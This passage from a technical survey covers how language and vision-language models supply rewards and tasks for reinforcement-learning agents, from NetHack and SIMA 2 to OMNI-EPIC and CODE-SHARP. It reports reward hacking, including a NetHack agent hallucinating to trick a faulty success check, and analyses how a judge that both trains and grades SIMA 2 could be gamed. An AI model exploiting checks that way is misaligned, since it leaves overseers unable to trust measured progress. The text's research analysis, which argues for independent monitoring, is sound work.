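where $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low rewards, which are mostly noise. The division makes repetition unprofitable. With $\beta = 1$, for example, the tenth "The door opens" is worth a tenth of the first, so the agent gains little by opening and closing the same door.

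An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent went down to dangerous levels too early. The agent with Llama 2's reward stayed alive longer and killed more monsters, which led to points later. Users could also steer the agent by adding one sentence to the judge's prompt. Stating a preference for gold increased the gold collected by 106%, and stating one for combat increased kills by 150%, but stating one for going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%.

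Klissarov and colleagues then combined this reward with the game's reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, and the agent trained with the combined reward succeeded about 30% of the time. But it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. While hallucinating, the agent sees monsters as other characters, and the benchmark counted the task as complete when one of them looked like the oracle.

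People, not the language model, wrote the faulty success check that created the loophole. Still, an agent trained with only the game's reward never found the trick. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences learned to survive and fight, and used those skills to exploit the check. When the team reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the new agent learned to go down the dungeon as intended. It would be hard to predict from the wording which prompt would produce the cheat.

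#### RL-VLM-F: comparing images

NetHack supplies its own captions, but most environments don't. Wang, Sun and colleagues removed the need for text by using a model that reads images. In their system, the judge keeps working while the agent trains:

1. The agent practises with the current reward network and stores camera images of what happened.
2. The system draws random pairs of these images. The judge first describes and compares them in free text, then reads its own analysis and picks the image that is closer to the goal. The system drops pairs in which the judge sees no difference.
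3. The reward network trains on all the choices so far, and the system recalculates the rewards for the agent's past experience.

The prompt was the same for every task except the sentence describing the goal. Asking the model for its analysis before its choice led to better agents on three of the four tasks where the team compared the two ways of asking.

The team tested the system on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. For a baseline, they trained agents on comparisons computed from each benchmark's own hand-written reward. The image judge matched or beat this baseline on every task except cloth folding, which Wang and colleagues had used as their example against reward code. Even there, it did better than the other automatic judges. The image judge beat the baseline at sweeping a cube into a hole. The team suspects this is because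 the hand-written reward also rewarded the robot for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

Wang and colleagues also asked the same models to score each image from 0 to 1. This worked less well than comparing pairs of images on all seven tasks. A likely reason is that nearly every image early in training shows a failure. On the drawer task, the judge therefore gave mostly zeros, and the reward network apparently learned to output zero for everything. When comparing two images, the judge can still prefer a slightly open drawer to a shut one. Its choices were more reliable when the two images differed more.

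The reward in these experiments did not use state variables, but the policy still received object positions from the simulator. In three of the tasks, the team also made the robot invisible so that the judge could focus on the object. Doing the same with a physical robot would require editing the arm out of the camera images. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) extends the approach to real-world tasks by having the judge compare images from existing recordings. The policy then learns from those recordings, with no new practice.

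A single image also can't show how the agent reached its current state. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) therefore gives the judge the first, middle and last frames of each stretch of behaviour. In preliminary tests, three frames were a reasonable compromise between detail and the number of images the judge must process.

### Scoring a whole attempt

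A model can also judge a video of the whole attempt. RoboCLIP, an early example described in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), gives one reward per attempt, equal to the cosine similarity between a vector for the video and a vector for the task description. Wang, Sun and colleagues ran it on three robot-arm tasks and got poor results. RoboCLIP works best when a person supplies a demonstration video instead of text.

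SIMA 2 uses a written rubric in place of vector similarity. The judge, a Gemini model, watches the video $\tau$ of an attempt at instruction $g$ and returns a score

$$J(\tau, g) \in [0, 100], \qquad \text{success if } J(\tau, g) \ge 50.$$

The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so, so unnecessary actions lower the score. The SIMA Team adjusted the prompt's wording until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired videos. Such pairs can test whether the judge ranks attempts correctly, but they don't determine which score should count as success.

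A single score per attempt, like other sparse rewards, works best for an agent that already succeeds some of the time, as SIMA 2 does.

### SIMA 2's training on its own attempts

SIMA 2 is a Gemini model that plays 3D games from the video image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing, then through reinforcement learning on tasks in the training games. People suggested most of these tasks, and a function for each task checked the result. Neither stage included ASKA, a Viking survival game in which players gather materials, build a village and recruit villagers. The SIMA Team then had the agent teach itself ASKA in a loop that uses three models.

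1. A second Gemini model, the proposer, looks at the current situation in the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from there. The SIMA Team calls this model the task setter. It runs alongside the agent and can change the task during play.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. The judge scores the video of the attempt.
4. The instruction, the attempt and the score go into a growing collection of experience. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the company's announcement, describes this as a bank that later generations of the agent train on.

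The proposer also receives the agent's latest evaluation results, so it can set more practice on weak skills. In its announcement, Google DeepMind emphasises that the agent can learn a new game this way without further human-generated data. The process still relies on human judgement for the rubric.

The SIMA Team gives few details about how the agent learns from these scores. It specifies online reinforcement learning for the earlier stage, but for this one it says only that it trained the agent on the scored experience. The team may have fine-tuned the agent to imitate its highest-scoring attempts, or it may have used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would also push the agent away from what it did in bad attempts. The choice would affect how quickly the agent improves and how strongly it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

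#### A fixed set of tasks in ASKA

To find out whether the scores alone could improve the agent, the SIMA Team first replaced the proposer with a fixed list of tasks written by people. These included gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At the start, SIMA 2 scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of attempts, scoring and training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more. It had learned, for example, to find a rain collector and put out a fire.

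#### The technology tree

The second experiment used the full loop. The SIMA Team prompted the proposer to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering, crafting and building. ASKA's crafting menu looks quite different from the menus in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it at first. The proposer assigned more practice with the menu, and the agent eventually learned to use it.

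The team then tested the agent on ASKA's technology tree, the chain of items a player must make to unlock later ones, with people giving the instructions. The agent got much further than it had before this training, and further than its predecessor, SIMA 1. It built a shelter within an hour of play. All of its training in ASKA had come from its own attempts.

#### Generated worlds

The SIMA Team also ran the loop in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from a text description or an image. Google DeepMind has since replaced Genie 3 with a newer version, announced in October 2026 in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). The agent practised in realistic urban scenes, mostly on navigation tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team then tested it in natural scenes it had not practised in, with tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the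 urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

In all these experiments the agent changed, but the method of improving it stayed largely the same. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls a process recursive only if the improved agent also improves the process that trains it. By that definition, SIMA 2 improves itself, but not recursively. The agent's practice doesn't make the judge more accurate, so scoring mistakes can persist from one round to the next.

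### When the same judge trains and grades

Those possible mistakes make some of SIMA 2's results hard to interpret. In both the fixed-task experiment and the Genie 3 experiment, the judge that supplied the training scores also measured the improvement. Suppose the judge gave 60 points to any video that ended with the agent standing at a campfire, whether or not the fire was out. An agent told to put out the fire could then get a passing score by walking up to it. Its score would climb over successive rounds as it would if the agent were learning to put out the fire.

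Comparing the agent with experienced players doesn't solve this problem, because the same judge scored their videos. The rubric may even have put the players at a disadvantage. A player who looks around before picking berries could lose points for unnecessary actions, while an agent trained on the rubric walks straight to the bush. Testing in natural scenes shows the new behaviour carries over to unfamiliar places, but a habit that earns undeserved points in a city may also earn them in a forest.

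The technology-tree test is better evidence because the judge did not affect the result. People chose the instructions, and the game's rules determined whether the agent could build a shelter. An agent that had only learned to appear to be working would not have got that far. However, the test covered a single game, and a good instructor can help an agent by timing the instructions well. The test therefore supports the claim that SIMA 2 learned useful skills from a model's scores, but it doesn't show that SIMA 2 mastered every task on the fixed list.

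The SIMA Team had already written on-screen text checks for ASKA and used them to compare SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 before any self-improvement. Running such checks after each round of training, on the tasks they can cover, would show how much of the rise in the judge's scores reflects real success. Rocamonde and colleagues made a similar recommendation in 2023, calling independent monitoring crucial for any agent trained on automated feedback.

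## The case for letting the model choose the tasks

Eureka and the image judges start from a task that a person has stated. Other researchers see this as the bottleneck, because an agent that relies on people for its tasks can learn only as many skills as they have time to name. These researchers want the foundation model to decide what the agent practises next, as SIMA 2's proposer did in ASKA.

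They also think that people have already written down which goals are worth having. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes human learning as a cultural process. People take up goals such as playing the piano or finishing college from one another, largely through language, and then change and combine them. An agent that learns alone can't do this, so there is little reason to expect it to arrive at goals that people care about. The paper uses a language model as a crude stand-in for human culture. *OMNI* (Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to choosing interesting tasks. Nobody has a good way to define or measure how interesting a task is, but a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned something about what people find interesting.

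### Suggesting goals from a description of the scene

Du and colleagues' system, ELLM, prompts a language model for goals while the agent plays. The model has no direct access to the game, so ELLM relies on a *captioner*, hand-written code that turns the environment's state into text. In Crafter, the prompt contains this caption, a list of verbs the agent can use, and the question "What do you do?", after two worked examples. The model outputs a few goals. ELLM then removes any goal the agent has already achieved in the current episode, so the agent can't earn reward by repeating it.

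A second captioner describes what the agent has just done. A text encoder $E$ turns this caption $c$ and each suggested goal $g_i$ into vectors, and the reward depends on the closest match:

$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i\, \cos\big(E(c), E(g_i)\big) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model suggests "chop tree" and "attack cow", and the agent chops a tree. If the threshold is 0.9 and the caption has a similarity of 0.95 to the first goal and 0.4 to the second, the agent receives a reward of 0.95. CLIP gives the same kind of score to an image and a sentence, but here both inputs are text.

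Du and colleagues changed Crafter so that the agent could attempt more useless actions, such as eating a zombie. They replaced the general-purpose "do" command with specific verb-noun pairs, made enemies easier to kill, and reduced the materials needed to build a table. With no reward from the game, the ELLM agent unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. Agents that looked only for novelty unlocked fewer than 3, and an agent with perfect suggestions and exact rewards unlocked about 9. Du and colleagues then used each trained policy to guide a new agent's exploration on seven specific tasks. ELLM was the only method that made some progress on all seven.

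About 65% of the model's suggestions were sensible, suited to the situation and possible in the game. Another 16% violated common sense, but these made up 32% of the goals that earned a reward. Their share may have risen because the agent can't collect a reward for an impossible goal, and this version of Crafter has plenty of senseless commands to try.

Leaving out a useful goal can do more harm than suggesting a silly one. The model's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe. An agent rewarded only for suggested goals gets no reward for making one, so it is unlikely to progress to mining stone.

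Du and colleagues also tested ELLM in Housekeep, a simulated home in which a robot puts away misplaced objects. They asked the model a yes-or-no question about every pairing of an object and a place, such as whether the vase belongs in the kitchen sink. Because the pairings were fixed, they could store and reuse the answers. During practice without the true reward, the ELLM agent put more objects in the right place than the novelty methods did in three of four rooms. The quality of the suggestions seems to limit how much the agent can gain from them, since ELLM did best in the two rooms where the model's answers identified more than 85% of the correct placements. In the other two rooms, they identified 50% and 67%.

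### Naming goals after the fact

ELLM's captioner also limits which behaviour can earn the agent a reward. The captioner must be able to describe the behaviour, and the behaviour must show up in a single step, so opening the dishwasher, closing it and then bringing an onion to the counter would not count as one goal.

LMA3, the system that Colas and colleagues built, avoids the captioner by working in a world that already consists of text. In CookingWorld, the agent reads descriptions of a kitchen and types commands to pick up, cut and cook things. It has 25 steps per episode and no list of goals. ChatGPT fills three roles:

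1. As the goal generator, it reads the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has achieved before. It then proposes a harder goal and splits it into two to four of those earlier ones.
2. As the relabeler, it reads the transcript of the new attempt and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, intended or not, with the step at which each happened.
3. As the judge, it decides whether the agent reached the main goal, each subgoal and each item on the relabeler's list.

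The relabeler lets the agent learn from failures. If the agent sets out to roast an apple but instead leaves a potato on a dining chair, the system stores the attempt as an example of putting a potato on a chair. LMA3 also gets its first goals this way. Its first episode consists of random actions, and for the next 4,000 episodes it practises goals that the relabeler has found.

Colas and colleagues kept the learning very simple because they wanted to study the goals. The agent has no neural policy. The kitchen is the same in every episode, so the agent remembers the shortest sequence of commands that achieved each goal and replays it. This method would fail if the knife started in a different place.

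Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, including "waste food" and "refrigerate the yellow apple". This count overstates the variety because it includes rewordings of the same goal, such as "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple". A better measure is a list of 69 goals that the researchers wrote by hand and kept from the agent. They searched the agent's memory with an exact checker and found working command sequences for 98% of these goals. So the agent had learned to do nearly everything that people would have asked for in this kitchen, although it sometimes described what it did differently.

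The judge was less reliable. On 100 transcripts that people also labelled, it accepted 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. The goal generator also had a narrow range, and nearly all its complex goals involved preparing a meal. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen setting, which offers little else to do. People still had some influence over the goals through the relabeler's prompt. When the team replaced 11 simple examples in it with more abstract ones, such as finding out whether anything is on the keyholder, the agent discovered a noticeably wider range of goals.

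Having a model read every attempt is expensive. One run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240 at 2023 prices. Colas and colleagues estimated that a large neural policy would need about a hundred times as many episodes, which would have cost more than $20,000.

### Inventing tasks for a robot arm

Reward code avoids most of that cost, so Zhao, Weber and Wermter (2024), in *Agentic Skill Discovery*, combined a task proposer with a Eureka-style search for rewards. A simulated robot arm starts with no skills at a table with two cubes, a plate and a drawer. GPT-3.5 reads the code that defines the robot's observations, along with lists of the tasks the robot has learned and failed so far, and proposes one new task at a time.

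A task that a model has just invented has no ground-truth metric to guide that search. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three success checks for each task and three reward programs for each check. The system trained with the reward programs and revised them over three rounds. Because the same model writes both the rewards and the checks, a wrong check may go uncaught. The search will then favour rewards that teach the wrong behaviour, and the system will store a skill that the robot doesn't have. A second model, GPT-4V, therefore looked at video frames of each policy that passed the written check. The system skipped this step for policies that failed, to save money.

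Zhao and colleagues then inspected the policies themselves. The counts below, for four of the tasks, show why they needed the second model.

| Task | Passed the written check | Of these, correct | Also passed GPT-4V | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up cube A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Open the drawer | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Push the two cubes together | 33 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Move the gripper over cube A | 30 | 30 | 23 | 23 |

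For pushing the cubes together, the written check was wrong about 32 of 33 policies, and GPT-4V caught 31 of those errors. On the easiest task, GPT-4V made the results slightly worse by rejecting seven good policies, but this matters little when 23 others remain. However, half of the stored policies for opening the drawer and pushing the cubes together were still bad.

Zhao and colleagues stopped after 24 proposals and considered 22 of them reasonable. By their count, the robot learned 17 skills. Each task took about six hours on six graphics processors. The language model worked only from text, and some of its proposals didn't fit the scene. For instance, it suggested closing the drawer when every episode began with the drawer closed. It also proposed several tasks that differed only in wording.

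### Measuring whether practice pays off

ELLM, LMA3 and Agentic Skill Discovery all leave the choice of task mostly to a language model. The model gets little information about the learner's progress beyond which goals the learner has reached or, in Agentic Skill Discovery, failed. Colas and colleagues want to fix this by having the agent track its own performance and use it to choose harder goals as it improves.

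One of LMA3's authors, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, had been developing a way to do this since at least 2007. He and his collaborators have the agent prefer tasks with high learning progress, the measure that CODE-SHARP uses to screen new tasks. If $p_i(t)$ is the learner's success rate on task $i$ at time $t$, its learning progress over the last stretch of training, of length $\Delta$, is

$$\mathrm{LP}_i(t) = p_i(t) - p_i(t-\Delta).$$

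A simple rule then chooses each task with a probability proportional to the size of the change:

$$P(i) = \frac{|\mathrm{LP}_i|}{\sum_j |\mathrm{LP}_j|}.$$

Because of the absolute value, a falling success rate also counts, so the learner returns to tasks it has begun to forget. The following example applies the rule to four Crafter tasks, using invented numbers.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Success rate now | Learning progress | Share of practice |
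|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 73% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 23% |
| Collect a diamond | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

At first, the learner spends most of its time on the wooden pickaxe. Once it can make one almost every time, its progress on that task drops towards zero and it shifts to practising the stone pickaxe. Nobody has to specify which task is harder. A working version also has to try every task now and then, because under this rule alone the success rate for the diamond would stay at 0%.

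The estimate needs a lot of data. If each success rate comes from 50 attempts and the true rate is around 50%, chance alone will typically shift the difference between two rates by about 0.10 in either direction. A task on which the agent has made no progress could then look more promising than the stone pickaxe does in the table. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 5,000 attempts per measurement, which is easy in a fast simulator but impractical on a physical robot.

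Pourcel and colleagues (2024) combine this rule with a language model that proposes goals. The model writes each goal as code, and the system samples from those goals by learning progress, so what the learner practises depends on its own results.

### Adding a sense of what is interesting

Learning progress doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. An agent could improve at each version for a long time without gaining a useful new skill.

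Suppose the task list in the Crafter table contained ten near-copies of the wooden pickaxe task, such as making the pickaxe while facing north, and each showed the same progress of 0.22. The rule, working as designed, would give the copies a combined 96% of the practice and cut the stone pickaxe's share from 23% to 3%.

*OMNI* still uses learning progress to choose tasks, but it also uses a foundation model to judge which tasks are interesting, so the agent concentrates on tasks that meet both criteria. According to Faldor and colleagues, this improved open-ended learning. CODE-SHARP's experiments include both OMNI and ELLM as baselines. But OMNI could choose tasks only within a narrow range of environments that people had defined in advance. An agent limited to such environments will run out of things to learn, however well the model chooses its tasks.

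### Writing the environment as well

OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor, Zhang, Clune and colleagues, also uses the model to create the environment. For each task, the model writes a Python program that places objects in a physics simulator, moves them, computes the reward, ends the episode and checks for success. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot from *Star Wars* that can move forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing.

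In one run, the archive started with three tasks that people had described, and the robot soon learned a fourth, crossing a bridge whose segments move up and down. One of the later tasks reached the archive like this:

1. **Proposal.** The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it, up to five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. Claude 3 Opus reads their descriptions and code and proposes something new. Here it combined two earlier tasks into a bridge with both gaps and moving segments.
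2. **Environment.** A second call to the model turns the description into code, with two platforms 25 metres apart and six segments between them, each rising and sinking every two seconds. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. **Interest check.** GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the system discards it before any training.
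4. **Training.** The robot starts from the policy it learned on the most similar solved task, in this case the earlier moving bridge, and trains for two million steps. This takes about an hour on two graphics processors.
5. **Success check.** The program tests whether the robot has reached the far platform. It had, so the task entered the archive and became material for later proposals.

The reward for this bridge gives 1 point for each step that the robot stays above the level of the platforms, plus a term for getting closer to the far side. The bonus for staying up resembles the one that kept the drawer shut, but here the episode ends only if the robot falls, so the robot loses no reward by reaching the far side. The success check is stranger because it accepts only positions within 25 centimetres of the centre of a platform three metres wide.

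When the robot fails a task, the model gets one chance to revise it. In the same run, the robot failed to cross 30 metres of ground with ten randomly placed rocks and trees, in a task that ended the episode if it touched any of them. The revised version placed nine obstacles in a grid with enough space to pass between them, and a collision deducted points but didn't end the episode. If the robot also fails the revised task, the system stores the task in the archive as a failure, and the proposer can take it into account. For example, after the robot failed to push a box across a moving bridge, the later platform tasks left out the box.

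The robot learned 16 tasks in this run and failed 6, and the interest check rejected 1. In another run, without the failed examples in the prompt, the robot learned only 7 tasks, and the proposer kept suggesting tasks much like those the robot had already failed. Over five repetitions with 25 tasks each, the robot learned a median of 63% of the tasks when it started from a related earlier policy and 37% when it started from scratch. Each task has its own policy, however, so no single agent in these experiments can do everything in the archive.

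Faldor and colleagues also generated 200 tasks without training the robot on any of them, assuming that it would learn them all. These tasks are much more ambitious. In one, the robot sorts bricks, metal and planks into bins on a building site while avoiding a bulldozer, and in another it clears tables in a busy restaurant. The proposer had been told that the robot, R2D2, cannot pick anything up, so the code for the building site counts a brick as picked up when the robot touches it. The run shows that the model can keep inventing varied tasks, but its tasks can drift beyond the robot's abilities if it never receives information about what the robot failed to learn.

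### Interest or progress

Researchers who let a model choose the tasks disagree about how far to trust its judgment of what is interesting. Clune and his colleagues rely on it heavily. They argue that every formula for interest so far has led to pathologies once a system optimised it, as when agents rewarded for novelty kept watching television static. A language model can weigh novelty, usefulness and surprise together without anyone defining them. It can also reject a dull task before the robot spends an hour on it, whereas measuring learning progress requires some training first.

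OMNI-EPIC goes further in this direction than OMNI because it doesn't calculate learning progress. Instead, the model is prompted to propose tasks that are not too hard for the robot, and it estimates difficulty from the lists of successes and failures. The standard for interest is also generous. A task needs only to be new, surprising, useful, reasonably challenging or fun to watch, so it is not surprising that the check rejected only 1 of 23 tasks.

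Oudeyer, Colas and their colleagues put more weight on what the learner measurably gains. A language model's estimates of difficulty come from human writing, so they reflect what is easy or hard for people. Few people write about how hard it is to walk between trees, but a robot like R2D2 couldn't do it. These researchers think open-ended learning depends on goals and skills adapting to each other, so a system needs to measure the learner's current ability. Learning progress provides such a measure without assumptions about what a robot should find difficult.

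But measuring progress can't make up for a goal that nobody proposed. If the model never suggests making a wooden pickaxe, there is no success rate to track for that goal. Researchers on each side also use ideas from the other. Colas and colleagues get their goals from a language model, and Faldor and colleagues suggest that future work could rank OMNI-EPIC's environments by learning progress.

A separate check for whether tasks are interesting probably adds more when a program generates the candidates than when a language model does. If a program combines every verb with every object, most of the tasks will be pointless, and choosing among them by learning progress will waste practice on those that happen to be learnable. A language model that writes tasks one at a time already leaves out most of the nonsense. Its mistakes are more likely to be about what this particular learner can do,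 which only training can reveal.

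## The case for building each new skill on earlier ones

A well-chosen task can still be too hard for an agent to learn directly. Mining a diamond in Crafter depends on up to nine earlier tasks, and an agent rewarded only for the diamond has to complete all of them by chance before it can learn anything. Bornemann and colleagues think that separate goals can't solve this problem, however sensible the goals are. They want each new reward program to use skills the agent has already learned and add only one new step.

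Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent has a 1 in 10 chance of stumbling on each new step during an episode. Its chance of completing nine unfamiliar steps in a row is one in a billion. An agent that has already learned the first eight, with 95% success on each, reaches the ninth step in 66% of episodes and completes it in about 7%. The reward is also easier to write, because the language model only has to specify what the new step requires, not the whole chain before it.

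Researchers were trying to build reusable skills long before language models. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov and colleagues compare a set of skills to a software library, whose users can write new programs without knowing how each function works. Skills help an agent explore, because it can commit to a whole behaviour instead of choosing one key press at a time. They also make it easier to tell which decision led to a good result. But skills can also restrict an agent. A fixed skill for opening doors may fail on a door that sticks, and an agent that can only choose among its skills can't then try jiggling the handle.

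In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 Python skills for the game NetHack, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, and used reinforcement learning to train two small language models to play. Over the same number of training updates, models that chose among the skills gained 7.2 times as much dungeon depth as models that chose individual game commands. Part of this gap may arise because one skill can carry out many game moves, so models using skills covered more of the game per decision. In a separate test without training, the team removed groups of skills. Models that could also use individual commands generally coped better with the loss than models that had only skills.

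In that experiment, people wrote the skills and the code that carried them out. In CODE-SHARP, a foundation model defines the skills, and the learner has to master them from scratch. Its skills also never take commands away from the learner, because a skill sets the current goal and reward while the policy still chooses every action.

### How a skill calls other skills

A skill program $\sigma$ in CODE-SHARP consists of a success condition $\phi_\sigma$, which returns 1 or 0 based on the current and previous states, and an ordered list of pairs $(c_i, u_i)$. Each $c_i$ is a condition that must hold before the agent attempts the skill, and $u_i$ is an archived skill that can make $c_i$ true.

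A recursive operator $\mathcal{T}$ uses these lists to pick the skill that the agent should work on now:

$$\mathcal{T}(\sigma, s) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{T}(u_i, s) & \text{if } c_i \text{ is the first condition of } \sigma \text{ that fails in state } s \\ \sigma & \text{if every condition of } \sigma \text{ holds in } s. \end{cases}$$

The system applies this operator at every step of the game, and the result is the *active skill*. The policy receives an encoding of the skill's name as the current goal, and the skill's success condition determines the reward. The archive contains no circular references, so the recursion always ends.

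Bornemann and colleagues published the full archive from one of their runs. These are the programs involved in making a stone pickaxe.

| Skill | Success condition | Conditions in order, with the skill that meets each |
|---|---|---|
| FindTree | Tree nearby | None |
| MineWood | Has wood | Tree nearby (FindTree) |
| PlaceCraftingTable | Table nearby | 2 wood (MineWood) |
| CraftWoodPickaxe | Has wooden pickaxe | 1 wood (MineWood); table nearby (PlaceCraftingTable) |
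| FindStone | Stone nearby | None |
| MineStone | Has stone | Wooden pickaxe (CraftWoodPickaxe); stone nearby (FindStone) |
| CraftStonePickaxe | Has stone pickaxe | 1 wood (MineWood); 1 stone (MineStone); table nearby (PlaceCraftingTable) |

Suppose the target is CraftStonePickaxe and the agent starts with an empty inventory in open grassland. A table costs 2 wood and each pickaxe costs 1. The operator then works through the game like this:

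| Situation | Path from the target to the active skill |
|---|---|
| No wood, no tree nearby | CraftStonePickaxe → MineWood → **FindTree** |
| No wood, next to a tree | CraftStonePickaxe → **MineWood** |
| 1 wood | CraftStonePickaxe → MineStone → CraftWoodPickaxe → PlaceCraftingTable → **MineWood** |
| 2 wood | CraftStonePickaxe → MineStone → CraftWoodPickaxe → **PlaceCraftingTable** |
| Table placed, no wood left | CraftStonePickaxe → **MineWood** |
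| Table nearby, 1 wood | CraftStonePickaxe → MineStone → **CraftWoodPickaxe** |
| Wooden pickaxe, no wood left | CraftStonePickaxe → **MineWood** |
| Wooden pickaxe, 1 wood, no stone nearby | CraftStonePickaxe → MineStone → **FindStone** |
| Wooden pickaxe, 1 wood, next to stone | CraftStonePickaxe → **MineStone** |
| 1 wood, 1 stone, table nearby | **CraftStonePickaxe** |

If the agent already knows the earlier skills, only the last row is new. The program for the stone pickaxe contains no code for trees or the wooden pickaxe, because the programs it calls handle them.

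The last row assumes that the stone was close to the table. If it wasn't, the third condition fails and the operator moves to PlaceCraftingTable, which needs 2 wood when the agent has only 1. The agent then finds a tree, mines another wood, builds a second table on the spot, mines one more wood and makes the pickaxe. This takes 6 wood instead of 4, but the model didn't have to predict the detour. If the agent passes the first table on the way, all three conditions hold again and it can make the pickaxe immediately.

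The prompt tells the model to put lasting conditions, such as having an item, before conditions about position, such as standing near a table. If the table came first, the agent would walk to it and then have to leave to look for stone.

The third row shows why a program needs the previous state as well. If MineWood's success condition were "has wood", an agent with 1 wood could earn the reward by standing still. The prompt for the code therefore includes an instruction to check resources against the previous state, so that only a gain counts.

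### Adding skills and repairing them

In each round, the foundation model proposes ten skills as outlines in plain language and pseudo-code. To keep them varied, the system draws a category for each skill, such as navigation, crafting or combat, from a list that people supplied. In a second stage, called the implementor, the model turns the outlines into Python. It can correct small errors, and it should reject any proposal with a condition that no archived skill can meet.

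The model then judges the proposals. It first writes out how the game's objects and rules depend on one another, then checks each program against that analysis. It is prompted to reject skills that amount to a single action, such as turning left, and skills so broad that almost anything would satisfy them. If one of the chosen programs crashes, the implementor gets up to three attempts to fix it.

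The remaining programs must still show learning progress of at least 0.05 in training. This test rejected 7% of the judge's choices in Craftax-Classic, 12% in XLand-MiniGrid and 19% in AI2-THOR. So the judge was usually right about what the learner could learn, but less often when the kind of world was less familiar.

A skill can enter the archive with a badly chosen prerequisite. CODE-SHARP therefore also picks an archived skill in each round, favouring those with low success rates, and has the model write five variants. A variant can add, remove or reorder conditions, call different skills, or change a number such as how much wood to collect. It can't change the success condition, because an easier condition would raise the measured success rate without improving the agent. In one case, the original program sent the agent down to the dungeon before it had made a stone sword, and the variant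 had it make the sword first.

Testing a variant requires no training. The policy receives only the name of the active skill, so a new list of conditions changes the order in which the agent uses its skills but not how it performs them. The system runs the existing policy with each variant and keeps the best one if it beats the original.

### Directing practice to the hard steps

Long chains of skills create a problem for training. If the system chose the diamond skill as a target more often, the agent would also spend more time collecting wood, since every attempt starts there. CODE-SHARP raises the reward for difficult skills instead. For a skill with success rate $\rho$, the reward is

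$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{\rho + \epsilon},\; 10\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A skill that succeeds 90% of the time earns about 1.1, one that succeeds 20% of the time earns about 5, and one that hardly ever succeeds earns 10.

The system also builds on rare successes. When the agent completes a target, or goes 200 steps without progress, the game continues and the system picks a new target. It favours skills whose conditions are usually hard to meet but already hold. For example, if the agent has iron but succeeds at mining it only 5% of the time, a skill that needs iron gets a weight of about 20. Because the game continues, the agent can still earn rewards after finishing a task, unlike in the earlier example, where opening the drawer cut off later rewards.

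In a longer run on the full version of Craftax, removing the preference for rare opportunities lowered the average score on a set of long tasks from 50.6 to 31.9. Removing the reward scaling as well lowered it to 21.2.

### Three comparisons

Bornemann and colleagues compared CODE-SHARP with ELLM, OMNI and CODE-FRP, which replaces CODE-SHARP's nested programs with flat ones that list every step. They did not compare it with systems such as Eureka that need a person to supply the task.

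In Craftax-Classic and XLand-MiniGrid, the agents trained for 100 million steps in each of five runs, with Qwen3-235B as the foundation model. In AI2-THOR, they trained for 2.5 million steps in each of three runs, with the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. ELLM's goals in Craftax-Classic came from answers its creators had published, so an older model probably wrote them. The table gives the median success rate over each world's achievements, with the mean in brackets.

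| | Craftax-Classic | XLand-MiniGrid | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP | 94.8% (67.2%) | 79.2% (61.6%) | 66.7% (56.1%) |
| Flat programs | 38.9% (44.2%) | 6.1% (22.8%) | 33.3% (44.0%) |
| ELLM | 8.1% (39.8%) | 29.7% (45.4%) | 0.0% (22.0%) |
| OMNI | 15.8% (39.2%) | 2.2% (19.3%) | 0.0% (20.1%) |

#### Craftax-Classic

The prompts didn't mention the game's 22 achievements, so CODE-SHARP had to discover them. Its agent made a stone pickaxe in 99.7% of episodes, compared with 77.9% for OMNI and 0.0% for ELLM. It also made iron tools about 95% of the time and mined a diamond 16% of the time, while ELLM and OMNI never did either.

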